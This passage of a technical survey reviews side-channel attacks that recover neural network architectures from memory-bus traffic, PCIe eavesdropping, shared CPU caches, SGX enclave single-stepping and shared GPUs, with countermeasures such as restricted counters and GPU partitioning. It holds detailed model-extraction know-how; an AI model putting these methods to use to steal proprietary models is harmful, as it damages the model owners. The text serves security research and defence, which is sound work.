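Unified memory can spoil these signals. Normally the main processor copies all the data into the GPU's memory before the network runs. With unified memory, the GPU instead fetches blocks of data, called pages, from the main processor's memory when it first needs them. *Demystifying Arch-hints* (2022) found that a kernel's running time then includes unpredictable waits for pages, and that some data goes straight into the GPU's cache without showing up as a read from the GPU's memory. But the fetching produces three new signals: the time the system takes to handle a missing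 page, the time it takes to move pages, and the amount of data it moves. Using these, the attack got about 95% of the order and types of layers right for almost all the test networks, though this figure doesn't cover the layers' dimensions. The researchers had converted the test networks to unified memory themselves, because they knew of no published networks that used it.

### Reused data and skipped zeros

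Many accelerators in small devices are designed to avoid memory traffic. Their arithmetic units pass data directly to neighbouring units, so the chip fetches each number once and uses it many times. Weerasena and Mishra studied two common designs of this kind. One keeps each weight in place until the chip has finished using it, and the other keeps each partial output value in place until it is complete.

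How much data the chip reuses depends on the architecture. When a filter moves one position across the image, most of the values under it are the same as before, and the units can pass them along. With a longer stride, fewer values overlap, so the chip has to read more new ones. Weerasena and Mishra count these reads, along with the on-chip accesses that distinguish AlexNet's 5×5 and 10×10 filters. They report recovering the complete architectures of four image networks (LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2), although they had to assume typical settings for the pooling steps.

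Weerasena and Mishra's method requires access that is much harder to obtain, and a probe on the memory bus would not be enough. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) divide attackers into those who can reach only the off-chip memory and the bus, those who can reach structures on the chip, and those who can plant malicious circuits during design or manufacture. Weerasena and Mishra's paper mentions malicious circuits as a risk when a device contains parts from many suppliers. The exact result for AlexNet doesn't replace Hua's 24 candidates, because it applies to an attacker who sees more.

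Skipping zeros also saves traffic, and it breaks the size equations. Developers can often set most of a network's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy, and a "sparse" accelerator then stores and fetches only the nonzero weights. If a developer zeroed 80% of the weights in AlexNet's second layer, the observer would count about 122,880 weights instead of 614,400, and any filter size calculated from that count would be meaningless. *SparseLock* (2023) reports that the earlier attacks fail on sparse and compressed networks for this reason, but that a newer attack called HuffDuff works on them.

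HuffDuff combines timing with an effect at the edge of an image. Shrivastava and Sarangi explain that a convolution does fewer multiplications there, which helps an attacker work out the size of the filter. If an image is blank except for one point, and the chip skips multiplications by zero, the amount of work depends on how many filter positions cover that point. A 3×3 filter with a stride of 1 and one row of padding covers a point in the middle from nine positions, but a point in the corner from only four. For a 5×5 filter with two rows of padding, the numbers are 25 and nine. The way the work changes as the point moves therefore depends on the filter's width. The attacker has to be able to choose the images, which someone who only records traffic can't do.

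Memory traffic can reveal information about a network's weights as well as its architecture. ReLU steps produce many zeros, and some accelerators save bandwidth by not writing them to memory. The number of writes then depends on the values the layer computed, and therefore on its weights. Hua and colleagues showed in 2018 that an observer who controls the input and sees only the writes can use this to learn about the weights, even when the data is encrypted.

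### Tapping a real machine

In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) attached a commercial protocol analyser to the PCIe link, which connects a computer's main processor to its GPU. They tested the attack on three of Nvidia's consumer graphics cards.

PCIe carries the network's weights when the main processor loads them, and it carries the commands that launch each kernel. Unlike the memory bus, it doesn't carry the GPU's reads and writes to its own memory. The PCIe traffic was unencrypted, so Zhu and colleagues could read the dimensions of each layer directly from the launch commands, without solving equations or ranking candidates. The traffic didn't include the layer types, so they identified these from the kernels, having first recorded known networks and noted which kernels went with each type of layer.

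The attack copied three image classifiers, with between 274,442 and about 15 million weights. Each copy required only one input image and took between five and 17 minutes to reconstruct, although only 1% to 2% of the recorded packets were useful. On 10,000 test images, the copies had the same accuracy as the originals. The architectures also matched, apart from differences that don't affect the output, such as missing "dropout" layers, which are active only during training.

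The networks had to be small because the analyser could store only 4 gigabytes in each direction. Traffic from a version of VGG-16 with about 500 megabytes of weights slightly exceeded this limit, since the link also carries a lot of control data. Zhu and colleagues point to a more expensive analyser with 64 gigabytes. An attacker who wanted only the architecture would need far less storage, because a single image produced at most 1,011 launch commands.

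Zhu and colleagues read the contents of messages, so strictly speaking this was eavesdropping rather than a side-channel attack. Encrypting the link would have stopped them, but they say that the ordinary GPUs of the time could not do this. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have been able to encrypt these transfers since the Hopper generation, so the result applies mainly to machines from before then and to cheaper ones that still lack the feature.

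Encrypting off-chip memory hides the data but leaves the addresses visible. The processor can encrypt data before sending it out and decrypt it on return, because a memory chip stores whatever it receives. But to store or retrieve that data, an ordinary memory chip needs the address in a form it can use. Hu and colleagues add that the address signals in GDDR5, the graphics memory of the time, run at a lower frequency than the data signals and are easier to tap.

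A processor may also rearrange the addresses by a fixed secret rule. This hides the data's real location, but each piece of data keeps the same address, so an observer can still match a read with an earlier write and count the distinct addresses in each layer. To prevent that, the processor would have to keep moving the data, which adds a lot of memory traffic.

The physical side has changed more since these experiments. On a graphics card with GDDR memory, the memory chips sit on the circuit board around the GPU, and signals run between them along metal tracks. In HBM, stacks of memory chips sit next to the processor on a thin slice of silicon. Each stack has more than a thousand very fine data connections, all inside the package, so there are no tracks on the board to probe. An attacker would have to open the package and reach the connections without breaking them, while the chip keeps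 running. That may not be impossible for a well-equipped laboratory, but none of the experiments above comes close. Some small devices present a similar obstacle. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* describes designs in which the accelerator shares a chip with the main processor or has its memory on the chip.

Memory on server circuit boards has proved easier to tap than many had assumed. In 2025 several academic teams used cheap parts to build interposers, small boards that fit between a memory module and its socket, and used them against servers with encrypted memory. They were attacking confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate and encrypt a computation so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The attacks targeted keys and protected data, not neural networks, but someone who can install an interposer can also watch memory addresses. This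 would expose a network that runs on the main processor, and any data that an accelerator keeps in the server's main memory. These interposers can't be used on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because it has no socket.

With HBM, the links that leave the package are the easiest to tap. Even if the messages on the link to the main processor are encrypted, they may still show when the GPU starts and finishes a piece of work. Every network in these experiments processes images, so how much this timing would reveal about a language model is an open question. Mohammadi and colleagues focus their survey on work from 2020 to 2025, but they still use the 2018 attack on an accelerator as their example of leakage through memory. They list attacks on transformers among the directions for future research.

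## Experiments with spy programs on shared CPUs

An attacker who can't open a machine may still be able to run a spy program on it and learn about a neural network from the cache that the spy program shares with the program running the network. Several research groups have recovered the architecture of networks running on a server's main processor (CPU) this way. In 2026, a related attack succeeded against networks protected by confidential computing.

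### Two ways to time a shared cache

Each core in a CPU has its own small caches, and all the cores usually share one larger cache. The caches hold data and program code in small pieces called lines, and a program can tell whether a line was in the cache by timing how long it takes to read.

Flush+Reload tests whether another program has used a particular line. The spy program removes the line from the cache, waits, and reads it again. If the read is fast, the other program has used the line in the meantime. This works only on memory that the two programs share, but they often share library code, because the operating system normally keeps one copy of a library's code for all the programs that use it.

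Prime+Probe doesn't need shared memory. Data from a given memory address can go only into a small section of the cache, called a set. The spy fills a set with its own data, waits, and reads the data back. If the read is slow, another program has used data that goes in the same set and pushed some of the spy's data out.

In *Cache Telepathy*, a fast Flush+Reload read took less than 75 clock cycles and a slow Prime+Probe read took more than 500, so both signals were easy to detect. But Prime+Probe was much noisier, because the cache doesn't always discard the line the spy tries to push out, so one use by the victim can look like several.

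Flush+Reload requires shared memory, which is a serious limitation in the cloud. Servers can save memory by merging identical pages that belong to different customers, and Flush+Reload can exploit these merged pages. The 2018 version of *Cache Telepathy* describes this merging as widely deployed in public clouds, but the 2020 version reports that most providers disable it for security. An attacker in a separate virtual machine would therefore usually have to use Prime+Probe.

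### Watching calls to library functions

Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, used Flush+Reload in an attack called DeepRecon. The victim's network ran on TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. TensorFlow has a separate function for each common type of layer and calls it once for every layer of that type. DeepRecon detects these calls and recovers the type and order of the layers from a single run. It doesn't recover their dimensions, because the same function handles convolutions of every size.

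Hong and colleagues tested the attack on 13 image classifiers. VGG-19 has 62 operations of the types they watched, and the counts averaged over ten runs differed from the true counts by a total of 1.1. For ResNet-50, which has about 170, the difference was 2.3. They also report higher average errors of 2.6 and 3.1, possibly because overcounts and undercounts in different runs cancel out only in the first calculation. The errors occurred in different places in each run, so an attacker could presumably remove many of them by comparing several runs.

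Hong and colleagues relied on knowledge of common network designs to get from this sequence to the full architecture. ResNets consist of two kinds of standard block, one with four convolutional layers and the other with three. The attacker identifies each block by counting its convolutions, recognises the network as ResNet-50, and takes the dimensions from the published design. If the network were a company's own design, the attacker would have no such reference and would recover only a list of layer types.

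A second test was explicitly closed-set identification, picking a network from a list known in advance. Hong and colleagues recorded each of the 13 networks 50 times and trained simple classifiers on the counts. The best classifier identified every network correctly, and the average accuracy was 90%. This is useful to an attacker because many developers take a published network and retrain only its last few layers. An attacker who recognises the original can download it, including its weights. A spy program running during the retraining can also count the layers the developer is changing.

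The attack doesn't reveal the weights. When Hong and colleagues varied the weights and inputs, TensorFlow's multiplication code ran the same way.

A busy server could make DeepRecon useless, because the cache shows that a function was called but not which program called it. Hong and colleagues ran a second, tiny network with a single convolutional layer alongside ResNet-50, and DeepRecon's total error rose from about 3 to 1,282. They meant this as a defence, but other customers using the same copy of TensorFlow would have a similar effect.

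*How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time* (2020) tested the same kind of measurement on less familiar designs. NAS stands for neural architecture search, in which a program tries many architectures and keeps the best. The attack uses Flush+Reload to record the order of the computations and how long each takes. The timing helps because a layer's running time depends on its dimensions, which the order alone doesn't show.

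The attack reconstructed ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image classifier that neural architecture search had optimised for CPUs, and MalConv, a malware detector. It didn't need to know which family either network belonged to. Two networks are a small sample, but this is better evidence than DeepRecon's that a spy program can reconstruct an architecture it has never seen.

### Counting the loops of a matrix multiplication

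Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, in *Cache Telepathy*, recovered dimensions as well. Their attack relies on the way CPU software carries out a convolution, which is usually as one large matrix multiplication. Each filter becomes a row of the first matrix, and each patch of the input that the filters cover becomes a column of the second. In the notation of the traffic equations, three numbers describe the multiplication:

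- number of filters = D_out
- weights per filter = F² × D_in
- number of filter positions = W_conv²

D_in is the number of filters in the previous layer, so dividing the second number by D_in and taking the square root gives the filter width F.

Memory traffic gives only the product of the first two numbers, which is why AlexNet's second layer had two solutions. An attacker who can measure the two numbers separately doesn't have this problem.

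The attacker measures the matrix dimensions by counting loop iterations. A large matrix doesn't fit in the cache, so the software processes it one block at a time. The block sizes are fixed for a given processor and are listed in the source code of OpenBLAS, a popular open-source library for matrix arithmetic. The spy program counts how often the code that copies each block runs.

Dimensions are rarely an exact number of blocks. OpenBLAS divides what is left over between the last two passes through the loop, which makes both of them shorter than the rest. If the time is proportional to the amount of data, then:

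- dimension = (passes − 2) × block size + 2 × (short time / normal time) × block size

If the block size is 512 and the last two of five passes each take three quarters as long as the others, the dimension is 3 × 512 + 2 × 0.75 × 512, or 2,304. If the dimension is no more than two blocks long, there is no full pass for comparison, so the attacker learns only a range.

ResNet-50 has many matrices as small as this, so Yan and colleagues used the neighbouring layers to narrow the ranges. In one case they measured 3,072 filter positions in one layer and between 524 and 1,536 in the next. Pooling, or a stride of more than 1, divides the number of positions by a square number. Only division by 4 gives a result in this range, so the grid's width must halve. (The true widths are 56 and 28.) They couldn't tell whether pooling or a stride of 2 had halved the width, so both stayed in the candidate set.

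A bypass delays the next multiplication because the processor must first add two layers' outputs together, so an unusually long pause shows where the bypass ends. The bypass must start at a layer whose output is the same size as the one it is added to. This method worked in the first of ResNet-50's four kinds of module, but in the last two the matrices were so small that the pauses were too short to tell apart.

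Yan and colleagues attacked OpenBLAS and MKL, Intel's own library, with both kinds of cache measurement. They counted the possible architectures before and after the attack:

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, Flush+Reload | 16 | 512 |
| OpenBLAS, Prime+Probe | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

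The figures in the top row depend heavily on how the layers are counted. For VGG-16, Yan and colleagues allowed 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 filter sizes, or 352 combinations, for each of the network's five distinct layers. That gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 trillion, possible architectures. In the 2018 version, they counted all 16 layers separately and started from more than 10³⁵ architectures, but ended with the same 16 candidates.

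The number of remaining candidates is therefore a better measure of the attack than the size of the reduction. Sixteen candidates would remain if the attacker couldn't tell whether VGG used pooling or a stride at each of the four steps between its five kinds of layer. If that explains the count, the candidates are nearly identical, and a rival who wanted to know roughly how much computation the network needs could use any of them. The count also depends on the assumption that the number of filters is a multiple of 64, and it includes each repeated layer or module only once.

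The attack worked less well against MKL because MKL handles small matrices differently, using a single loop that reveals the largest dimension but only the product of the other two. Prime+Probe was too noisy to follow this loop. Most of the 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates come from the last kind of module in ResNet-50. Without that kind of module, there would be 41,472.

Yan and colleagues also estimated the cost of training every candidate, assuming each took two days on a GPU at $3 an hour. The total was about $2,000 for 16 candidates, $74,000 for 512 and $884,000 for 6,144. Even then, the most accurate candidate might not be the original, as Hua and colleagues found with AlexNet.

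The experiments ran on a four-core workstation. The spy and the victim shared an operating system, and the victim used one core. A cloud server has many more cores and customers, which means more noise. It may also split each multiplication among several cores, in which case the attacker would have to combine their loop counts.

### Matching whole traces

In GANRED (Liu and Srivastava, 2020), the attacker runs their own network, records its cache use with Prime+Probe, and changes the network until its trace resembles the victim's. The attacker doesn't need to identify functions or loops in the victim's software. The name refers to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and a second is trained to distinguish them from real examples. GANRED replaces the second network with a numerical comparison of the two traces.

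According to *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026), GANRED searches the layers in order. It tries every option for the first layer, keeps the best match, and moves on to the second. Other searches take so long because their candidates multiply with each layer. With 100 options for each of 16 layers, GANRED makes 1,600 comparisons, whereas testing every combination would take 10³². Liu and Srivastava used GANRED to recover the exact structures of AlexNet and three versions of VGG.

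Park and colleagues point out that GANRED can only identify a setting correctly if it is on the list of options. If the victim network uses an unusual filter size, GANRED finds only the closest match, and the error may then distort the comparisons for later layers. AlexNet and VGG use very common settings, so they don't test this limitation.

### Timing an enclave one instruction at a time

Park and colleagues attacked networks protected by SGX, Intel CPU hardware that runs a program in an enclave, an area of memory that the operating system cannot read. Enclaves also cannot share memory pages with other programs, so the attack could not use Flush+Reload.

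The operating system still decides when the enclave runs and can interrupt it at any time. Park and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the operating system, such as a dishonest cloud provider. This attacker has much more power than a customer who rents space on the same server. They used an existing tool, SGX-Step, to interrupt the enclave after almost every instruction and record how long each one took.

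A single reading is nearly useless because many instructions take about the same time. An interrupt also sometimes comes too late and covers two instructions, or too early and covers none. Park and colleagues therefore averaged 50 recordings of each victim network. They aligned the recordings by which memory pages the enclave was using, which the operating system can see even though it can't read the pages' contents.

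The attacker next works out which function of the machine-learning library each instruction belongs to. Each function contains different instructions in a different order, so it produces its own pattern of fast and slow readings. A neural network trained on these patterns labels every reading with a function. It needs long stretches of readings, because sequences of fewer than five instructions are very similar across functions.

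The attacker merges consecutive readings with the same label to get a list of functions in the order they ran. The library runs a particular function at the start of each layer, so the attacker can divide the list into layers and count them. The functions within a layer identify its type. In a simplified example from the paper, a convolutional layer runs functions 1, 2 and 3, and a fully connected layer runs functions 1, 5, 6 and 7. If a labeling error leaves a layer that doesn't exactly match any known type, the attacker chooses the closest.

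The attacker again works out a layer's dimensions by counting passes through loops, each of which appears as a repeated pattern in the readings taken inside a function. For example, the function that adds a constant to each output of a fully connected layer loops once per output, so three passes mean three outputs. For a convolution, the attacker finds the number of filters, the filter size and the output width in this way, then uses the width equation to calculate the stride and padding.

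Park and colleagues trained the attack on 300 randomly generated image networks and tested it on 100 others. They did this for three libraries: Darknet, TensorFlow Lite and ONNX Runtime. The attack found the right number of layers in every test network, and their types were almost always right too. It did less well on some of the dimensions:

| Share correct | Darknet | TensorFlow Lite | ONNX Runtime |
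|---|---|---|---|
| Number of filters | 96% | 89% | 83% |
| Filter size | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| Output width of convolution | 99% | 88% | 88% |
| Outputs of fully connected layer | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Size of max-pooling window | 71% | 58% | 72% |
| Average for all components | 97.3% | 96.4% | 93.6% |

The bottom row gives the paper's headline figures, which are the average share of a network's components that the attack recovered correctly, counting both layer types and dimensions. A network with one wrong dimension among 40 components would score 97.5%, so the 97.3% for Darknet is not the share of networks recovered completely. The lowest score for a single network was 75.0% on Darknet, 68.2% on TensorFlow Lite and 65.5% on ONNX Runtime.

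The training and test networks also came from the same generator, which used 24 basic arrangements of layers. To check that the attack works on other arrangements, Park and colleagues tried it on two well-known networks on Darknet. For LeNet, which has five main layers, the attack identified every layer type correctly but got the dimensions of one convolutional layer and one pooling layer wrong. For VGG-7, which has seven, its only mistake was one activation function (the simple operation, such as ReLU, that follows a layer). These results fit the averages, though both networks are very small.

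The recovered LeNet architecture was still useful despite its mistakes. Park and colleagues used it to create altered images meant to fool the original network, and 57.8% of them succeeded. Images made with four well-known architectures succeeded at most 34.0% of the time. For VGG-7, the rates were 83.4% and at most 46.0%. Hu and colleagues had similarly found on GPUs that substitutes with the right layers but the wrong sizes were still effective.

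Intel's AEX-Notify feature makes it much harder to interrupt an enclave after each instruction. Both the processor and the enclave's software must support it, and according to Park and colleagues, most common frameworks for writing enclaves don't yet. Other researchers have shown that similar interruptions work on AMD's, Arm's and Intel's newer confidential-computing hardware for CPUs. Park and colleagues expect their method to work on this hardware too, but all their results are from SGX.

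### Real servers and larger models

Most of these attacks begin with a study of the victim's software. Hong and colleagues analysed one version of TensorFlow, and Park and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the exact version of the library and has a copy of the program in the enclave. When the library changes, someone has to repeat part of the analysis by hand. This is a modest obstacle if the victim uses open-source software, as many do. Closed-source software can be studied too. Yan and colleagues worked out MKL's block sizes by feeding it larger and larger matrices and noting when the number of loops increased. But this method required them to run MKL themselves, which an attacker can't do with software that a company keeps in-house.

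A compiler can turn a network into a standalone program that uses no shared library, which leaves no common code for Flush+Reload to monitor. Park and colleagues cite DeepCache, a 2024 attack that works on such programs by using Prime+Probe to detect how the compiler has arranged the data for the cache. It depends on the compiler's optimisations much as *Cache Telepathy* depends on block sizes.

Newer server processors make the cache measurements harder. In older Intel designs, the shared cache was inclusive, which means it held a copy of everything in the cores' private caches. When a spy pushed a line out of the shared cache, the line also disappeared from the victim's private cache, and the spy could detect when the victim fetched it again. The shared cache in modern Intel Xeon server processors is non-inclusive, so the victim can keep using its private copy without the spy noticing. Park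 and colleagues say that this limits both *Cache Telepathy* and GANRED. It doesn't affect their own attack, which times instructions rather than the shared cache.

Apart from MalConv, all the networks in these experiments are image classifiers, and all are much smaller than current language models. Larger matrices would help *Cache Telepathy*, because it has trouble only with dimensions of two blocks or less. The 8-billion-weight Llama model has a width of 4,096 and a feed-forward dimension of 14,336, so both would be easy to measure while the model reads a long prompt. When the model writes one token at a time for one user, the input is a single row of numbers. Libraries often have a separate routine for that case, and an attacker would have to analyse that routine first.

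Model size is more of a problem for an attack that stops after each instruction. The example readings in Park and colleagues' paper are around 9,000 clock cycles, or about 3 microseconds on their processor. The Llama model does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token. If one instruction can do 16 multiplications, each token takes 500 million instructions. Stepping through them would take about 25 minutes, and making 50 recordings would take most of a day. However, the model's layers are all alike, so the attacker might need to step through only one. That would be about 16 million instructions, compared with an average of 4 million readings for the Darknet test networks, so slowness alone doesn't rule out the attack.

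Yan and colleagues chose CPUs because Facebook and Amazon were using them widely to run networks at the time, but the largest models now run on accelerators. There, the matrix multiplication loops run on a separate chip with its own cache, so a spy program on the CPU can't count them. Calls to library functions still go through the CPU, so Hong and colleagues argue that DeepRecon would work just as well with a cluster of GPUs. The results they report, however, are from an Intel laptop processor. At best, watching these calls would give an attacker the order and types of the layers. To get the dimensions, the spy program would have to run on the GPU as well.

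## Experiments with spy programs on shared GPUs

Cloud providers can run several customers' programs on one GPU, so a spy program may run on the same chip as someone else's neural network. In most experiments since 2018, the spy program has identified which network from a known list was running, or found one dimension of a very small network. *Leaky DNN*, a 2020 attack on networks in training, recovered the layers and their settings.

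### How two programs share a GPU

By default, programs on an Nvidia GPU take turns. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) explain in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that a hardware scheduler gives each program a time slice, during which it has the whole GPU to itself. Nvidia hasn't fully disclosed how long a slice lasts, but the researchers' measurements on three consumer graphics cards imply a maximum of about 2.1 milliseconds. Nvidia also offers a Multi-Process Service, which lets programs run at the same time when none of them needs the whole GPU.

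The programs slow each other down in both modes. When they take turns, a program's data may no longer be in the cache at its next turn, so it has to fetch them from off-chip memory. Programs that run side by side also compete for memory bandwidth and arithmetic units, so each slows down when the other is busy.

A spy can detect this by timing its own work or by reading performance counters, which are the chip's running totals of events such as cache misses and memory writes. Developers use them to find out why programs are slow. An Nvidia GPU shows a program only the counters for its own kernels, but other programs affect those counts. If a neural network pushes the spy's data out of the cache, the spy's count of cache misses goes up.

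Cache attacks that work on CPUs are harder to carry out on GPUs. In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) considered Prime+Probe virtually impossible on a GPU because thousands of threads use its small caches at once and a spy can't tell which thread caused a particular miss. The researchers therefore relied on counter totals instead of watching individual cache sets.

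### Reading the spy's own counters

Naghibijouybari and colleagues attacked a small neural network as it trained, using one from Rodinia, a standard set of GPU test programs. Their spy ran 100 short kernels beside it on an Nvidia GTX 745, a consumer graphics card. Each kernel kept the caches, memory and arithmetic units busy, and the spy read its counters after each one, so the sampling rate depended on how long the kernels took.

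The researchers varied the number of neurons in the network's input layer from 64 to 65,536 and made ten recordings for each size. They then trained simple classifiers to identify the size from statistics such as the average and spread of each counter. The number of writes to off-chip memory was among the most useful counters. The best classifier had an average precision of 88.6%, meaning that about 89% of its predictions of a given size were correct, on average.

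This is far from recovering an architecture. The classifier had to choose among sizes it had seen during training, and there were only 11 of these if each size was double the one before. The size of the input layer is also one of the easiest dimensions to learn by other means, because anyone who uses the network has to supply an input of that size. Naghibijouybari and colleagues confirmed that the same leaks exist on two other Nvidia GPUs, a Tesla K40 and a Titan V, but they report accuracy only for the GTX 745.

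In *Leaky DNN*, Wei and colleagues sampled the counters between the victim's time slices. Each time the GPU switches from the victim back to the spy, the spy has extra work to do, such as reloading data that the victim pushed out of the cache. The amount of extra work depends on what the victim was doing, so the spy can follow the network from layer to layer by taking a series of readings. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), the attack worked between separate virtual machines and recovered the layer composition and the network's hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses before training. Mohammadi and colleagues add that it recovered layer dimensions.

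A spy that gets one reading per turn can follow the layers only if each layer lasts long enough. Suppose the victim's turns last 2.1 milliseconds, as on the cards Kim and colleagues tested. The 8-billion-weight Llama model needs at least 0.13 milliseconds per layer to generate a token on an H100, so about 16 layers could run between two readings. Each layer takes much longer during training because the GPU processes many tokens together. By the arithmetic formula given earlier, an A100 needs at least 5 milliseconds to process 4,096 tokens in one layer of width 4,096, which is more than two turns. Training also repeats the same steps thousands of times, so a spy can combine readings from many passes.

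*EZClone* (2023) predicts a network's architecture from aggregate GPU profiles, which contain totals instead of a record over time, so for some purposes an observer may not need a series of readings.

### Timing the victim's turns

Kim and colleagues spied on a network without using counters or competing for any particular resource. Their spy times a kernel that does nothing for 2.5 milliseconds, which is slightly longer than one time slice. The kernel runs for about 2.1 milliseconds, waits while the victim has its turn, and then runs for the last 0.4. The measured time beyond 2.5 milliseconds is roughly the length of the victim's turn, which varies because a program doesn't always have enough work to fill a time slice.

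The experiment covered 20 image classifiers from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families during training. The attacker first recorded 100 rounds of training for each network, then tried to identify the network from a single new round. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 94.4% across an RTX 2080 Ti, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 4090. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The score was 94.8% when the victim trained on the same images as the attacker and 94.0% when the victim used different ones, so the pattern depends almost entirely on the network, not its training data.

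This is closed-set identification, although Kim and colleagues call it model recovery. Their recordings contain some information about structure. For example, VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its repeating pattern is visibly longer. It might be possible to estimate the depth of an unknown network this way, but Kim and colleagues didn't try.

Other programs on the GPU make the attack less reliable. On the RTX 4090, with one to three extra programs running, the F1 score averaged 85.9% when the same number ran during the attack as during the attacker's training recordings. It fell to 50.2% in the worst case, when one extra program ran during the recordings and three ran during the attack.

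### Spying from a neighbouring GPU

Large networks often run on servers with several GPUs that can read each other's memory over fast links, which Nvidia calls NVLink. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) used these links to carry out the Prime+Probe attack that had seemed impossible four years earlier. Their server was an Nvidia DGX-1 with eight P100 GPUs.

When one GPU reads another's memory, the data are cached on the GPU that holds the memory. A spy program on one GPU can therefore reserve memory on the victim's GPU and run Prime+Probe on that GPU's cache. Read times ranged from about 250 to 850 clock cycles and fell into four distinct groups, depending on whether the data were on the spy's own GPU or the other one, and whether they were in the cache. The spy needs only ordinary user access. It stores its measurements on its own GPU so that they don't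 disturb the cache it is monitoring.

Dutta and colleagues used the resulting map of hits and misses to tell which of six known programs was running on the other GPU. In a preliminary test on a network with one hidden layer, they distinguished four possible sizes of that layer. The cache measurements are much more detailed than counter totals, but they haven't yet revealed the architecture of an unknown network.

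*NVBleed* (2025) examines the links between GPUs. Nvidia's profiling software includes counters for NVLink traffic, one of which gives the total number of bytes a GPU has received over all its links. This total could reveal a lot about a language model whose layers are split among several GPUs. The GPUs usually have to combine their partial results twice per layer, once after the attention step and once after the feed-forward block. Each time, they exchange d numbers per token, where d is the model's width. At 2 bytes per number, a model with L layers exchanges 4 × L × d bytes per token, times a factor that depends on the number of GPUs and how they combine the results.

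For the three models that were indistinguishable by their total memory traffic, this gives:

| Layers | Width | Weights read per token | Exchanged per token, before the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 12.9 GB | 262 KB |
| 32 | 4,096 | 12.9 GB | 524 KB |
| 128 | 2,048 | 12.9 GB | 1,049 KB |

Memory traffic depends on L × d² and link traffic on L × d, where L is the model's depth and d is its width. Dividing the first by the second gives the width, which can then be used to find the depth. An observer who had both totals wouldn't need to find the layer boundaries. This is only a calculation, and it assumes that the observer knows the number of tokens and how the operator divided the model.

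### Restricted counters

Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia in 2018. Their university, UC Riverside (2018), announced that Nvidia would let system administrators block ordinary programs from reading the GPU's performance counters. *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) reports that Nvidia then published a security advisory and later released a driver patch. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia's profiler now typically requires special privileges and that security-sensitive systems disable it entirely. These restrictions block the method used in *Rendered Insecure* and *Leaky DNN* unless the administrator leaves access open.

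This defense does nothing against a spy that relies on timing. Kim and colleagues point out that ordinary users can also still get coarser measurements from a standard Nvidia tool that shows how busy the GPU is and how many programs are using it, which would help an attacker allow for background noise.

Vendors could also keep the measurements but make them less precise. Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested this on a related leak, the amount of free memory on the GPU, which a spy could use to work out which of 50 websites someone was visiting. With strict limits on how often the spy could check, its precision was still about 40%. Rounding the amounts to 8 megabytes cut it to about 7%. They expected similar limits to work for counters but didn't test them. Rounding to 8 megabytes would also barely change the figures for a language model whose layers take up hundreds of megabytes.

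### Hardware partitions

Nvidia's stronger protection is Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which it introduced with the A100 in 2020. MIG divides a GPU into up to seven partitions, each with its own cores, its own part of the shared cache and its own channels to off-chip memory. Gu and colleagues confirmed by experiment that programs in different partitions can't push each other's data out of the cache. This stops Prime+Probe and most other attacks that depend on a shared resource.

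Gu and colleagues nevertheless found a leak between partitions on the H100 and H200. When a program launches a kernel, the GPU issues a memory barrier, which makes it finish certain memory operations before starting others. The barrier slightly delays one type of read in all the other partitions. A spy program that repeatedly times these reads can tell whether the victim is launching many kernels or few.

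Gu and colleagues recorded 20 language models this way, 300 times each, with varying prompts. The models were small, such as the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, and each handled one request at a time. A classifier identified the models with an F1 score of 94.3%. This is again closed-set identification, and the recordings are probably too coarse to count layers directly. The 1.3-billion-weight GPT-Neo launched about 19,000 kernels in one run of at most three seconds, or more than 6,000 per second. The spy took 5,000 readings per second, which they reduced to 1,000 for the classifier, so each remaining reading covers several launches.

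The leak depends on the GPU generation. On the older A100 and A30, launching a kernel didn't trigger a barrier, and the attack failed. Nvidia told Gu and colleagues that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate the partitions better and weaken the signal. AMD's MI300X has a similar partitioning feature, but the researchers had no hardware to test it on. AMD said it would advise customers to keep following its existing guidance on side channels.

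Partitions also share some parts of the machine. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack that identified image networks through the A100's address-translation cache, which MIG didn't divide. The attack worked only while the network was loading, and Nvidia says it fixed this in the Hopper generation. All partitions still use the same PCIe link to the main processor. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is among the papers that describe attacks using delays on that link. Such attacks need a victim that uses the link heavily, for instance because it is training or its weights don't fit in the GPU's memory. A model that stays in GPU memory and only answers requests hardly uses the link.

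### Renting whole machines

A developer who rents every GPU in a server keeps other customers' programs off it, including spy programs like the ones in these experiments. Gu and colleagues expect GPU partitions to appeal mainly to users with light workloads, while services with many users need more hardware. The largest language models take up many whole GPUs anyway.

Renting the machine still leaves some outside observers. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CLOAKLM* that the cloud provider still owns the hardware and the links between servers, and that another customer's GPU may be connected to the same NVLink network. The provider could also attach a probe to the PCIe link.

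An official log would restore the access to counters that Nvidia has restricted since 2018, and it could record the network's own memory traffic, not just the effect of that traffic on a spy program's counters. The verifier would still need assurance that the operator hadn't altered the figures. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the tamper-resistant hardware and monitoring software for this don't exist yet.

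## Experiments that measure electromagnetic emissions and power

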